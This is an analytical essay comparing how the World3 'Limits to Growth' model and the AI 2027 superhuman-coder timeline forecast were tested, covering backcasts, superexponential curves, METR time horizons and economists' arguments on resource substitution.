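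The forward run from 1850 avoids this difficulty, but its result depends heavily on its starting values. If Cole and Curnow had put the 1900 values into a model whose equations do not refer to dates and called the first year 1850, every event would have come fifty years early. In Forrester's model, the collapse came early in the twenty-first century, so relabeling alone would have moved it to about 1970. The run counts against the model only if it used realistic figures for 1850, in which case growth in the model must have been much faster than in the real world.

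The 1850 run probably used World2. The essay blames the failures on "Forrester's guesswork", and *Modelling the World* (Bloomfield 1984), a thesis on system dynamics with a long account of this debate, includes a backcast of World2 and discusses that model's anomalies. The essay also says that Cole and Curnow, in a paper for *Nature*, found both World2 and World3 highly sensitive when run backwards. The 1850 run should therefore count against World3 only to the extent that the two models share the fault.

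The writer Kevin Kelly similarly pointed out that World3 itself collapses about a century after it starts, whether it starts in 1600 or 1800. We would again expect this constant delay if someone had changed only the label on the starting date. But World3 does contain some dates. American Scientist mentions that the effect of health services on life expectancy switches to a different table in 1940, so anyone who starts the model in 1600 has to decide how to handle that switch.

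Donella Meadows accepted that World3 could not simulate the world from the Industrial Revolution to whatever follows it. It is reasonable not to expect a model of an industrial economy to explain the seventeenth century. But if the relationships of 1800 were too different from those of 1970 for the model to describe both, the modellers need some reason to think that those of 2070 will be similar enough.

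*Anomalies and Social Experience* (Bloomfield, 1985) compares how modellers in this debate reacted to such failures with the strategies that the philosopher Imre Lakatos described among mathematicians who meet a counterexample. A mathematician may refuse to accept the example as genuine, restrict the theorem to exclude it, or look for the faulty step in the proof. Similarly, a modeller may say that nobody should run the model backwards, that it applies only after 1900, or that one of the curves is wrong. The third response is the most useful because it gives other people something to check. Bloomfield's thesis includes several versions of one World2 curve, the effect of material living standards on the death rate.

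### The MIT reply

The American edition of the Sussex book ended with a 24-page reply from the MIT team. They said the Sussex group had misunderstood the purpose of the model, which was to improve people's understanding of long-term problems, and that the group's philosophy of modelling was suited to precise, short-term prediction. They also accused the group of attacking "the straw man of perfection". Governments make decisions with long-term effects every day, the team argued, and should use the best model available instead of waiting for a perfect one.

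In *Modèles de simulation et de prévision sur une grande échelle*, Cole (1975) himself acknowledged that the big economic models of the time typically forecast well for only a few quarters, even though they had some of the best social data available. Meeting the economists' standards of measurement would therefore still not have given the MIT team a reliable forecast for 2050, which is a good answer to some of the criticism. Cole also saw history as a warning against excessive scepticism, since Keynesian economics had once been highly controversial too.

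But the model's purpose is a defense only against criticism of the curves' details. The team had told readers to trust the general pattern, and that pattern changed when the Sussex group ran the model with technical progress. A model meant to teach people that growth ends in collapse has to produce that result under assumptions that reasonable people might hold.

The team replied to those runs that the critics had assumed what they wanted to prove. It is hardly surprising, the team wrote, that growth can continue exponentially if technology improves exponentially too. The team also accused the group of treating technology as a "cost free, purely beneficial, miraculous force". The depletion table supports the team on the first point, since a 4 percent annual saving cancels 4 percent growth.

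The critics were sometimes too hopeful. They thought it reasonable to expect a breakthrough in fusion power within 30 years that would supply cheap and almost unlimited energy, and said people could turn to oil sands and shale if it took longer. They admitted that some of their changes to the model might seem too optimistic. Page, who wrote the population chapter, suggested that the MIT figures would prove too low. MacNeil points out that they were too high, because *The Limits to Growth* projected 7 billion people for about 2002 and the world reached that number roughly eight years later.

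### MacNeil's criticism of the Sussex standards

MacNeil accuses the Sussex group of making a "fetish" of precise data when it judged the MIT team's assumptions about pollution, while accepting very loose assumptions about future technology. Craig Sinclair, for example, argued that pollution was best treated as a local matter because there were so few reliable global data on it. MacNeil thinks such arguments replaced a need for action with a need for more statistics. He also argues that the Unit, which became a leading centre for the study of innovation, passed on to that field a habit of counting only the benefits of new technology, which he calls "toxic positivity". He is open about writing from a commitment to ending economic growth.

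The charge of a double standard applies to only part of the book. Cole and Curnow were doing a sensitivity analysis. To show that the collapse was fragile, they needed only a plausible alternative that removed it, not proof that technology would improve at a given rate. But Pavitt wrote that no crisis of the kind in the models would occur if historical trends in society, politics and technology continued. That is a forecast, and it needs the same sort of evidence that the group demanded from MIT.

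The demand for precise global data could also have led people to ignore a real danger. *The Limits to Growth* said that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 if people kept burning fossil fuels at a growing rate. The measured figure was 370. Sinclair, by contrast, doubted that anyone knew enough about the effects of many pollutants to recommend safe levels.

### Comparisons with later data

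Data from after 1972 test World3 better than any backcast. Turner (2008) compared the model's scenarios with observations from 1970 to 2000. He judged them by the approximate size and trend of the main variables, which is appropriate because World3's makers said it could not give exact predictions. The standard run fitted the data well, and better than the scenarios in which people adopt technology on a large scale or choose to stabilise population and industry. Turner also corrected the common claim that *The Limits to Growth* had predicted a collapse before 2000. The standard run shows no collapse by then, so continued growth up to that date did not refute it.

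Herrington's comparison, which used later data, began as a Harvard thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst 2020), and led to the article that the Club of Rome summarised in 2021. By then the standard run was no longer one of the two closest scenarios. One was the run with doubled resources, which ends in a collapse caused by pollution. The other assumed rapid technical progress, and growth gives way to a milder decline. Fifty years of data were therefore not enough to distinguish the collapse that the MIT team had warned about from the gentler outcome that its critics thought possible.

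In 2023, Arjuna Nebel and colleagues recalibrated World3 to fit recent data. In the original standard run, according to Resilience, industrial output starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s. The recalibrated model still collapsed, but most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later. Its better fit is a result of calibration and does not validate the model. The study shows that parameter values that fit the record can still produce a collapse, but not that all values that fit would do so.

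### Why a match during growth is weak evidence

All of these comparisons cover years in which the main quantities were still growing or had only just stopped. After 30 years of 4 percent growth, people have used only about 15 percent of the resource that lasts 71 years, or 58 of the original 400 years' worth. Unless shortages already affect output, a model without limits will fit those 30 years just as well as one with limits, as it would have fitted the years to 1970, but it will fail badly 41 years later, when the resource runs out.

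The good forecasts in *The Limits to Growth* are open to the same objection. Anyone who extended the trends of the 1960s would have expected more people and more carbon dioxide by 2000. The standard run may have fitted better than the stabilised world up to 2000 because people did not adopt the policies that the stabilised scenario assumed. Its better fit is therefore weak evidence that mines, pollution and hunger would end growth in the way World3 describes.

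Cole wrote in 1975 that the long horizons of global models make them much harder to calibrate and test. In practice, he wrote, modellers can only divide the historical data, using one part to build the model and the other to check it. For World3, both parts would come from a period of growth.

Evidence for a future downturn has to come mainly from the separate links that would cause it, such as how quickly mining costs rise as ores become poorer, or how much pollution reduces harvests. Climate models also project conditions that nobody has measured, but, as Hayes explains in American Scientist, they deal mostly with physical and chemical processes that scientists understand well, and they rest on decades of carefully checked measurements. Few of World3's links have comparable support. The model's dates can also be tested. In the standard run, industrial output begins to fall in the mid-2020s.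 If actual output keeps growing well into the 2030s, that run will have failed, though a defender could still recalibrate the model and move the peak again.

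## How the AI 2027 timeline forecast was tested as a whole

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025, and almost a million people visited its website within weeks. In one of the story's five research appendices, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic used a computer model to forecast when AI would take over writing AI software.

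The code was public, so critics could run the complete model, as Cole and Curnow had done with World2 and World3. The computational physicist titotal made the most thorough attempt in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025).

### From time horizons to a superhuman coder

The AI 2027 model forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. It starts from METR's time horizons. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80 percent horizons, which are shorter because the system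 must succeed more often. The model used the 80 percent horizon, which was about 15 minutes in early 2025.

Each forecaster chose the horizon that would mark a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months, and Lifland chose 10 years to allow for the differences between METR's tasks and real work. They estimated that the next doubling of the horizon would take 4.5 months, and gave about 40 percent probability to each of two curves. On the first, every doubling takes 4.5 months. On the second, which they called superexponential, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The model then adds a few months for the new coder to become cheap, and speeds up progress throughout to account for AI's help with AI research.

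The forecasters had two main reasons for expecting each doubling to take less time than the last. METR's time horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, twice as fast as over the whole period since 2019. They also thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, because an amateur can often do a week-long job by following tutorials, while a year-long job needs experience.

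Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, has since measured how difficulty rises with task length, using the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose by about the same amount each time task length doubled. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. These results don't support the idea that doublings keep getting easier, but the forecasters' argument was mostly about tasks that take weeks or years, which are much harder to test.

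### Why the curve becomes infinite

If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

t = T × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even an endless series of doublings takes only T/α months. With the forecasters' central figures, this is 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, and the horizon passes every finite length before then. When titotal calculated the horizon for 2030, the result was a negative complex number.

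The starting horizon doesn't appear in T/α, so it doesn't affect when the curve becomes infinite. The table shows that it matters little even for a finite goal. These calculations leave out the research speed-ups and assume 167 working hours per month.

| Start and goal | Doublings | If all take 4.5 months | If each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
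| 15 minutes to 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months | 46 | 206 months | just under 45 months |

A Reddit user called mambo-12345 ran the last case in the real program. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median was 2035, probably because many simulations used the other curve, on which the starting horizon matters a great deal.

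No AI has a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and titotal accepted that the forecasters could defend their curve as an approximation over a short period. The run is still informative because the model is also insensitive to realistic inputs. Lifland's threshold was about 80 times Jurkovic's. If every doubling of the horizon took the same time, their dates would be 28 months apart, but because each doubling is faster than the last, the gap is only about 8 months. The choice of curve therefore determined much of the forecast that should have rested on evidence about superhuman coders.

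That makes α one of the most important numbers in the model. The original version fixed it at 10 percent in every simulation. The curve becomes infinite after 90 months if α is 5 percent, and after 30 months if it is 15 percent.

Kevin Kelly made a similar complaint about World3, but it was hard to judge without the starting values of each run. The complaint about AI 2027's curve can be settled with algebra, because the 45 months depend only on T and α.

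### Research speed in 2022

titotal also ran part of the model backwards. The program multiplies each day's progress by a research speed, measured relative to 2024. This speed was about 1.1 at the start of the simulation and rises as AI improves. When titotal reversed the time step, the speed in 2022 came out at about 0.6. A rise from 0.6 to 1.1 is an increase of about 83 percent (titotal gives 66 percent). Yet Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were making algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 percent faster than it would be without them.

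titotal thinks the forecasters entered 1.1 as the current speed to represent that estimate, and did not notice that their equation then gave speeds well below 1 for earlier years. To get 1.0 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 from the same equation, they would have had to set the speed at the arrival of a superhuman coder to only 1.17, which is hardly a speed-up at all.

This is a better test than running World2 and World3 backward, where negative feedback loops magnified small errors. The research speed-up is a positive feedback loop, so errors in today's figure should shrink as the equation is run back to 2022. Jurkovic's estimate was about the period since 2022, so the equation ought to fit those years. That makes it harder to argue that the equation only applies once AI gives researchers real help, much as the MIT team said that World3 did not apply to earlier centuries.

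### Two curves through the same data

METR had only 11 data points at the time, to which titotal fitted two curves with three adjustable numbers each. The first was the forecasters' superexponential curve without research speed-ups. In its best fit, the first doubling took 0.3855 years and each later one was 8.38 percent shorter than the one before, so the curve became infinite after 0.3855 / 0.0838 = 4.6 years. The second curve also grew faster than an exponential but never became infinite. The two fitted the data about equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite time horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

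Lifland replied that if growth really was superexponential, he found titotal's curve less plausible than the report's, though he agreed that the choice was fairly arbitrary. World3's match with the years up to 1970 had the same weakness, because in both cases the data end before the alternatives diverge.

Some of the public evidence for AI 2027 came from a graph of a rising curve, which Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander shared and compared with new AI systems. titotal found that the model had not produced this curve, so the comparison did not test the model. The graph's caption said that each doubling was 15 percent easier, not 10, and the graph left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the fit look better. Lifland then compared the curve with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that it did not represent them.

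The mistake also misled critics. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. A reader called this strong evidence against AI 2027, because the line on the graph reached four hours by the end of the year. Although GPT-5 was far below that line, it was close to the model's superexponential curve without the speed-ups, which gives 30 minutes after one doubling of 4.5 months and about an hour by the end of 2025.

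### The benchmark that did not enter the simulation

The forecasters preferred a second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It begins by predicting when AI will score 1.5, their estimate of the best human performance, on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks from METR. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores. It is hard to estimate from such data where the curve will level off, so they assumed a maximum of 2.0. They reported that other maximums, from 1.75 to 2.25, made little difference.

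titotal pointed out that all of these were above 1.5. With a maximum of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. The MIT team had made a similar mistake when it doubled World3's resources and called the collapse robust, since neither team had tried the change most likely to alter the result. When titotal let the data determine the maximum, the fit indicated that scores had almost stopped rising. Lifland's answer was that this made no sense either. METR's own reference solutions score 1.0, so a curve that levels off at 0.5 must be wrong.

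The simulation never used the fitted curve, which gave an 80 percent range from early 2026 to early 2027. Lifland instead entered September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic entered August 2025 to November 2026. titotal at first said that the write-up had left out these dates, and called the omission a falsehood. The dates were in a table in the RE-Bench section, so titotal corrected the article and apologised, but still thought most readers would have assumed that the simulation used the fit.

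Nordhaus made a similar criticism of World2, but Forrester at least said openly that he relied on judgement. Readers of AI 2027 could see real data and a fitted curve, but would have had to study the table or the code to learn that the forecasters had put in their own dates.

### The forecasters' replies

Lifland, writing for himself and Kokotajlo, awarded titotal a $500 bounty for finding errors. He agreed to correct the graph and to explain that the dates for RE-Bench were adjusted by judgement. He also stopped arguing that growth was superexponential on the grounds that companies had begun to release their models sooner after training, after titotal showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was. An updated model already treated α as uncertain.

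Lifland did not give way on the main issue. He said that there were no data for many of the things that will affect AI progress, and that leaving them out would also be a judgement. He called the model the "least bad" one available and thought it better to publish it so that others could see the reasoning and improve on it. The MIT team had defended World3 in nearly the same terms. Lifland's argument proved partly right, since METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that one of its researchers had published a simplified version of the group's next model.

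One critic suspected that the forecasters had tuned the numbers to match their intuitions. Lifland said he had tried not to, but had probably done so to some extent, and that having so many free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. Another contributor to AI 2027 described the model as a rough check on a story the team believed for other reasons. Kokotajlo thought this understated the model's role. The modelling had helped move his median estimate for the arrival of advanced AI from 2027 to 2028 shortly before publication, and he said the team would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 seem implausible.

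The 15-nanosecond run suggests that the superexponential curve would have given an early date for almost any level of AI ability in 2025, so getting an early date from it was not a useful check. But that curve had less than half of the probability, and Lifland said that without it, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would still be more than 10 percent. His updated model had medians of 2029 and 2030, with a 25 to 40 percent chance by the end of 2027. The critique weakened the case for the forecast but did not show that 2027 was impossible.

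### From the AI Futures Model to November 2026

In December 2025 the group replaced the original with the AI Futures Model. It forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Like Cotra's Biological Anchors, the new model calculates how much effective compute this would take, but it extrapolates from METR's time horizons instead of comparing AI with brains and evolution.

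The group has revised its forecasts repeatedly since then. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new data. METR's time horizons were growing faster, so Kokotajlo reduced his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. But Kokotajlo also cut the 80 percent horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a 4-month doubling time, that cut alone makes the forecast about six months earlier.

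By August the group had lost some confidence in the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had "huge weaknesses". They said it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people still disagreed strongly about superexponential growth. They added two other ways to set the requirement, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and on AI companies' revenue. titotal had criticised both the horizon requirement and the superexponential curve 14 months earlier.

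The latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), moved the dates much further. It cites a study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, in which METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system good enough to replace a company's human researchers, at some point in 2027.

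The model failed this test because it underestimated how quickly AI would speed up research. The group considered several explanations but could not settle on one. It kept using the model but discarded every simulation that did not match the 1.7-fold speed-up. The remaining simulations put the Superhuman AI Researcher in February 2027, compared with July 2027 to mid-2028 for the simpler extrapolations. This calibration relies on the few per cent of simulations that happened to have unusually fast settings. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later again.

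The evidence behind the 1.7 is hard to examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Tadepalli (2026) at first largely agreed with METR but later became less comfortable with that view. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, he argues that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration, and that faster AI research does not show that AI will soon surpass experts in other fields, where data may be slow to collect.

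### The forecast and the measured horizons

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. By these measures the scenario was too fast, although the group estimated that AI's contribution to research in November was five months ahead of it.

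METR's measurements show very fast growth. The 50 percent horizon was about an hour in March 2025. A year of growth from there would give:

- about 3 hours, if it doubled every 7 months, as it had on average since 2019
- about 6 hours, if it doubled every 4.5 months
- nearly 8 hours, if the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one 10 percent less

By then METR had tested Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is above all three figures, but only the first falls outside the range. The comparison is rough, because METR has changed its tasks and the AI 2027 model used 80 percent horizons. But it supports the forecasters' view that the slower long-run trend was out of date. Cotra had relied mostly on that trend in January, when she forecast about 24 hours for the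 end of 2026. By March she thought that forecast was much too low.

It is less clear whether the doubling times are shrinking. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, which suggests acceleration. But METR's first estimate for 2024 and 2025 was 3.5 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for the plot that METR updated in November, so growth has not sped up compared with that first estimate. A shift to a faster but steady rate would explain the data as well as a curve that accelerates toward infinity.

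Long horizons are also difficult to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities AI needs for research are getting harder to measure as they improve. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. It also found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size would shift a forecast by only about five months. The error would matter more if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were also more skilled, because this could distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler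 could not test for this.

The larger doubt is about what the horizons mean for real work. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares AI 2027 with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and finds that the scenario's horizons at 80 percent success are more than 100 times too long. Some of that gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. If 15 percent of the tasks were impossible, an AI would have to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. That could shorten the measured horizon a lot, but it is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference by itself.

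World3's curves took decades to separate from the alternatives, but AI 2027's will do so much sooner. By November 2027, the 50 percent horizon would be about 140 hours if it keeps doubling every 4.5 months, and about 3,500 hours, or 21 months of work, if each doubling takes less time than the last. To tell these forecasts apart, METR would need tasks that take a skilled person months and a way of knowing how long they take. Even a measured horizon of 3,500 hours would not show that the curve becomes infinite, because a curve like titotal's could pass through the same point and stay finite.

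## Substitution and technical change in the World3 debate

The Sussex group could turn World3's collapse into continued growth by changing the rate of technical progress. But it is hard to see how much progress is enough in a model of about 150 equations. In *Lethal Model 2*, Nordhaus reduced the problem to one equation for production and one for growth. In these equations, people can overcome a shortage by substituting other inputs for the scarce one or by learning to get more output from all their inputs.

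### Elasticity of substitution and essential inputs

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. In a chapter of *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (Smith, 1979), Joseph Stiglitz defines it as the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If copper becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to machinery and manufacturers respond by using 1 percent less copper per unit of machinery, the elasticity is one. If they use 0.5 percent less, it is 0.5, and if they cannot change their designs, it is zero.

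The elasticity matters most when a resource becomes very scarce. In the invented economy below, R is the supply of a resource and E is all other inputs to production. R, E and output all start at 1, and the resource earns 10 percent of all income.

| Elasticity | Output | Output if R falls to 1/10 | Output if R falls to 1/100 | Extra E needed to restore output when R is 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
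| 0.5 | 1 / (0.9/E + 0.1/R) | 53% | 9% | no amount is enough |
| 1 | E^0.9 × R^0.1 | 79% | 63% | 67% |
| 2 | (0.9√E + 0.1√R)² | 87% | 83% | 21% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, each unit of output takes at least 0.1 units of the resource, however much of everything else people use. Nordhaus calls such an input "essential". Stiglitz uses the word more broadly, for any input without which nothing can be produced. The resource in the middle row is essential only in Stiglitz's sense, because output is zero when R is zero, but a tiny amount of R is enough if people have enough of everything else.

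### Four lethal conditions

Nordhaus describes the world economy with a standard production function:

Y = H × L^0.6 × R^0.1 × T^0.1 × K^0.2

Here Y is output, H the level of technology, L labour, R the yearly flow of natural resources, T land and K capital. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when that input increases by 1 percent, and equals the input's share of income. If every elasticity of substitution is one, the exponents stay constant. If the elasticities are below one, the exponent of the slowest-growing input rises towards one and the rest shrink towards zero, so that input alone eventually determines how fast the economy can grow.

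Nordhaus lists four conditions under which growth must eventually stop or go into reverse, unless technology improves:

1. Natural resources are essential. Output ends up shrinking as fast as the supply of resources.
2. Land is essential for growing food. Output stops growing, and income per head falls as fast as the population rises.
3. Population grows faster when incomes rise. People then stay at the edge of subsistence, and if resources are essential too, the number who can survive shrinks towards zero.
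4. Pollution rises in proportion to output, nature removes it slowly, and a catastrophe follows above some threshold. Output then has a ceiling.

Nordhaus illustrated the fourth condition with carbon dioxide. He supposed that catastrophe comes when the air holds 600 billion tonnes more carbon than it once did. If nature removes 1/120 of the excess each year, it removes 5 billion tonnes a year at that threshold. About two-thirds of emissions stay in the air at first, so people could emit 7.5 billion tonnes a year forever without crossing it. In 1992 they were emitting about 6 billion. If nobody could reduce emissions per unit of output, the world economy could never grow more than a quarter beyond its 1992 size. Nordhaus added that nobody had shown that these premises were realistic.

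Nordhaus's view that World3 met all four conditions is too severe. The third is doubtful, because population growth in World3 slows as industrial output per person rises. He also said that nothing abundant can replace land in the model, although industry in World3 supplies farms with tractors and fertiliser that raise the harvest from the same fields. His claim about the first condition is stronger, because industry in World3 can spend more capital on mining poorer ore but cannot use that capital to make the same goods from less metal.

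The MIT team had tested its result by doubling the stock of resources, doubling farm production and removing the limits on pollution. In Nordhaus's view, such tests do not fundamentally change any of the four conditions, and the resulting collapses were no surprise, since "nothing but dead bunnies have been put in" the hat. If resources are essential and their supply shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, doubling the stock can at most double output, and after 139 years output is back where it started. Removing the limits on pollution does eliminate the fourth condition, but the others remain, and any one of them is enough to cause collapse.

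### How much progress is enough

To get a growth rate, Nordhaus assumes that capital grows in step with output and that people use up a fixed fraction of the remaining resources each year. With the exponents above, income per head then grows at the rate

g = (h − 0.2n − 0.1d) / 0.8

where h is the yearly rate of technical progress, n is population growth and d is the rate at which the flow of resources shrinks. The 0.2 is the combined exponent of land and resources, which more people have to share. Dividing by 0.8 allows for capital, because people who produce more can also build more machines.

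Nordhaus assumes population growth of 1 percent a year and depletion of 0.5 percent. Technical progress then has to exceed 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25 percent a year for incomes to rise. The middle columns of the table follow from this equation, and the last column follows from the first lethal condition. If resources are essential, output eventually grows at h − d, and income per head at h − d − n.

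| Technical progress per year | Growth of income per head (elasticity of one) | Income per head after a century | Eventual growth if resources are essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.31% | 27% lower | −1.5% |
| 0.25% | 0 | unchanged | −1.25% |
| 1% | 0.94% | about 2.5 times as high | −0.5% |
| 2% | 2.19% | about 9 times as high | 0.5% |

In rich countries, technical progress of this general kind has historically been 1 to 2 percent a year, at least four times the rate Nordhaus's equation requires. He concluded that a simple change to the model reverses the whole argument for collapse, but he had made two changes, adding technical progress and setting the elasticity of substitution to one. If resources are essential, technical progress must exceed 1.5 percent a year, which is in the middle of the historical range. The record of past progress is therefore reassuring only to someone who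 already believes substitution is fairly easy.

Resource-saving progress is more powerful. Stiglitz points out that any steady rate of it lets a constant population maintain its consumption, even if resources are essential, because people can make the same goods with a little less of the resource each year.

One rate of improvement largely determines the result, as algorithmic progress does in Cotra's forecast. Nordhaus stresses that the result changes abruptly at a threshold. In his model, human societies decay towards extinction if the rate is just below it, and living standards rise forever if the rate is just above it.

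### Boyd's run and the MIT team's objection

In a short 1972 note in *Science*, Robert Boyd showed how much World2's results depended on its assumptions about technology. He added technology to Forrester's model as a variable that grew over time and eased the pressure on food, resources and the environment. The model then produced rising living standards instead of collapse. Boyd had chosen the new links to represent what technological optimists believe, so the result could not show that they were right. It did show that adding their assumptions to the model was enough to produce their conclusion.

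*The Limits to Growth* explains that World3 has no single variable for technology because different inventions affect different parts of the model. Meadows and colleagues tested particular technologies instead. In one run, nuclear power doubles the resources that people can extract, and from 1975 recycling cuts the new material needed for each unit of output to a quarter. The recycling gain happens only once, so if output grows by 4 percent a year, resource use returns to its old level after 35 years. Boyd, the Sussex group and Nordhaus all assumed that technology would keep improving.

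The MIT team told the Sussex group that such runs assume what they are meant to prove. The historical record cannot test the assumption, because the world economy has never had to grow while its total supply of materials shrank. *The geo-politics of resilience* quotes the development economist Mahbub ul Haq making a similar complaint against the MIT team. He objected that they lived in an age of dramatic technological progress and simply assumed that it could not continue.

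The 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, lowered the curve for resource use to reflect the savings industry had made since 1972, but according to Nordhaus it still did not let such curves improve over time. In its baseline run, food production per person peaked in 1994 and then fell by 40 percent over three decades. Farmers actually produced more food per person in the early 2020s than in 1994. Continuing improvement in crop yields is an obvious part of the explanation, though other parts of the model could also have been wrong.

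### Solow's lecture

Robert Solow had criticised *The Limits to Growth* in a 1973 article, but in a lecture to American economists he started from the pessimists' assumption of no technical progress. This is the main case in *La economía de los recursos o los recursos de la economía* (Solow, 1974), the Spanish version of "The Economics of Resources or the Resources of Economics". Solow left out progress to find out what substitution could do without it. He granted that continued progress was only an assumption, but thought the opposite assumption was much less plausible.

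Solow considered two extremes. If industry can replace exhaustible resources completely at some finite cost, for example with fusion or solar energy, then running out of them is not a catastrophe. If output per unit of resources cannot rise much above its present level, catastrophe is unavoidable. World3's makers had assumed conditions much closer to the second case.

For the cases in between, he asked how much each person in a constant population could consume forever. That amount is zero if the elasticity of substitution between resources and other inputs is below one. If the elasticity is exactly one, the amount is above zero only when capital has a larger exponent than resources in the production function.

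The second condition is easiest to follow with Nordhaus's exponents, 0.2 for capital and 0.1 for resources. If labour and land stay the same, people who double their capital can produce the same output with a quarter of the resources. Suppose they add 2 percent of the original capital every year. Capital after t years is 1 + 0.02t times its first level, and yearly resource use can fall to

1 / (1 + 0.02t)²

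of its first level. After 50 years people use a quarter as much, and after 100 years a ninth. If we add up every year to infinity, total use comes to only about 50 years' worth at the original rate, so a 50-year supply lasts for ever. With equal exponents, yearly use would fall only as 1 / (1 + 0.02t). That sum grows without limit, and any stock eventually runs out.

This calculation assumes that machines never wear out. If 5 percent wear out each year and the capital stock is worth three years' output, replacing them takes 15 percent of output at first, and all of it by the time capital has grown almost sevenfold. Substitution is then not enough without technical progress. World3 does include wear, which is one of the reasons growth ends in the model.

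Solow said we know very little about which side of the dividing line the world is on, though the few signs seemed favourable. His evidence came mainly from work by Nordhaus and Tobin.

### Georgescu-Roegen, Daly and the limits of matter

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen thought that the laws of thermodynamics ruled out this kind of argument. He called Solow's result a "conjuring trick" in a comment on Stiglitz's chapter in Smith's volume. In his account of production, agents such as workers and machines turn materials into goods. More or better machines can reduce waste, but no machine can create the materials it works on or is made of. He also complained that building the extra capital would use up the resources it was supposed to save.

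The last complaint is not quite fair. New machines are part of output in Solow's model, so the model already counts the resources that go into them. But it assumes that people can make both machines and consumer goods from ever smaller amounts of material. In the calculation above, capital reaches 21 times its initial level after a thousand years. People then produce the same output as before, including the same yearly addition of machines, with 1/441 of the resources. The algebra would even allow a millionth, but Georgescu-Roegen is right that it does not make such reductions physically possible.

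Recycling delays the depletion of a resource. Solow himself said that people never recover a whole kilo of copper from a kilo in use. If they recover 90 percent each time, one kilo provides ten kilos of use in all, and at 99 percent it provides a hundred. The total is finite at any fixed rate below 100 percent.

Energy is a weaker example for Georgescu-Roegen's case. Nordhaus quotes Georgescu-Roegen's remark that the earth's whole stock of natural resources is worth no more than a few days of sunlight, and he therefore counts no separate cost for entropy, the steady loss of usable energy. Georgescu-Roegen thought the scarcity of matter might eventually prove more serious than that of energy.

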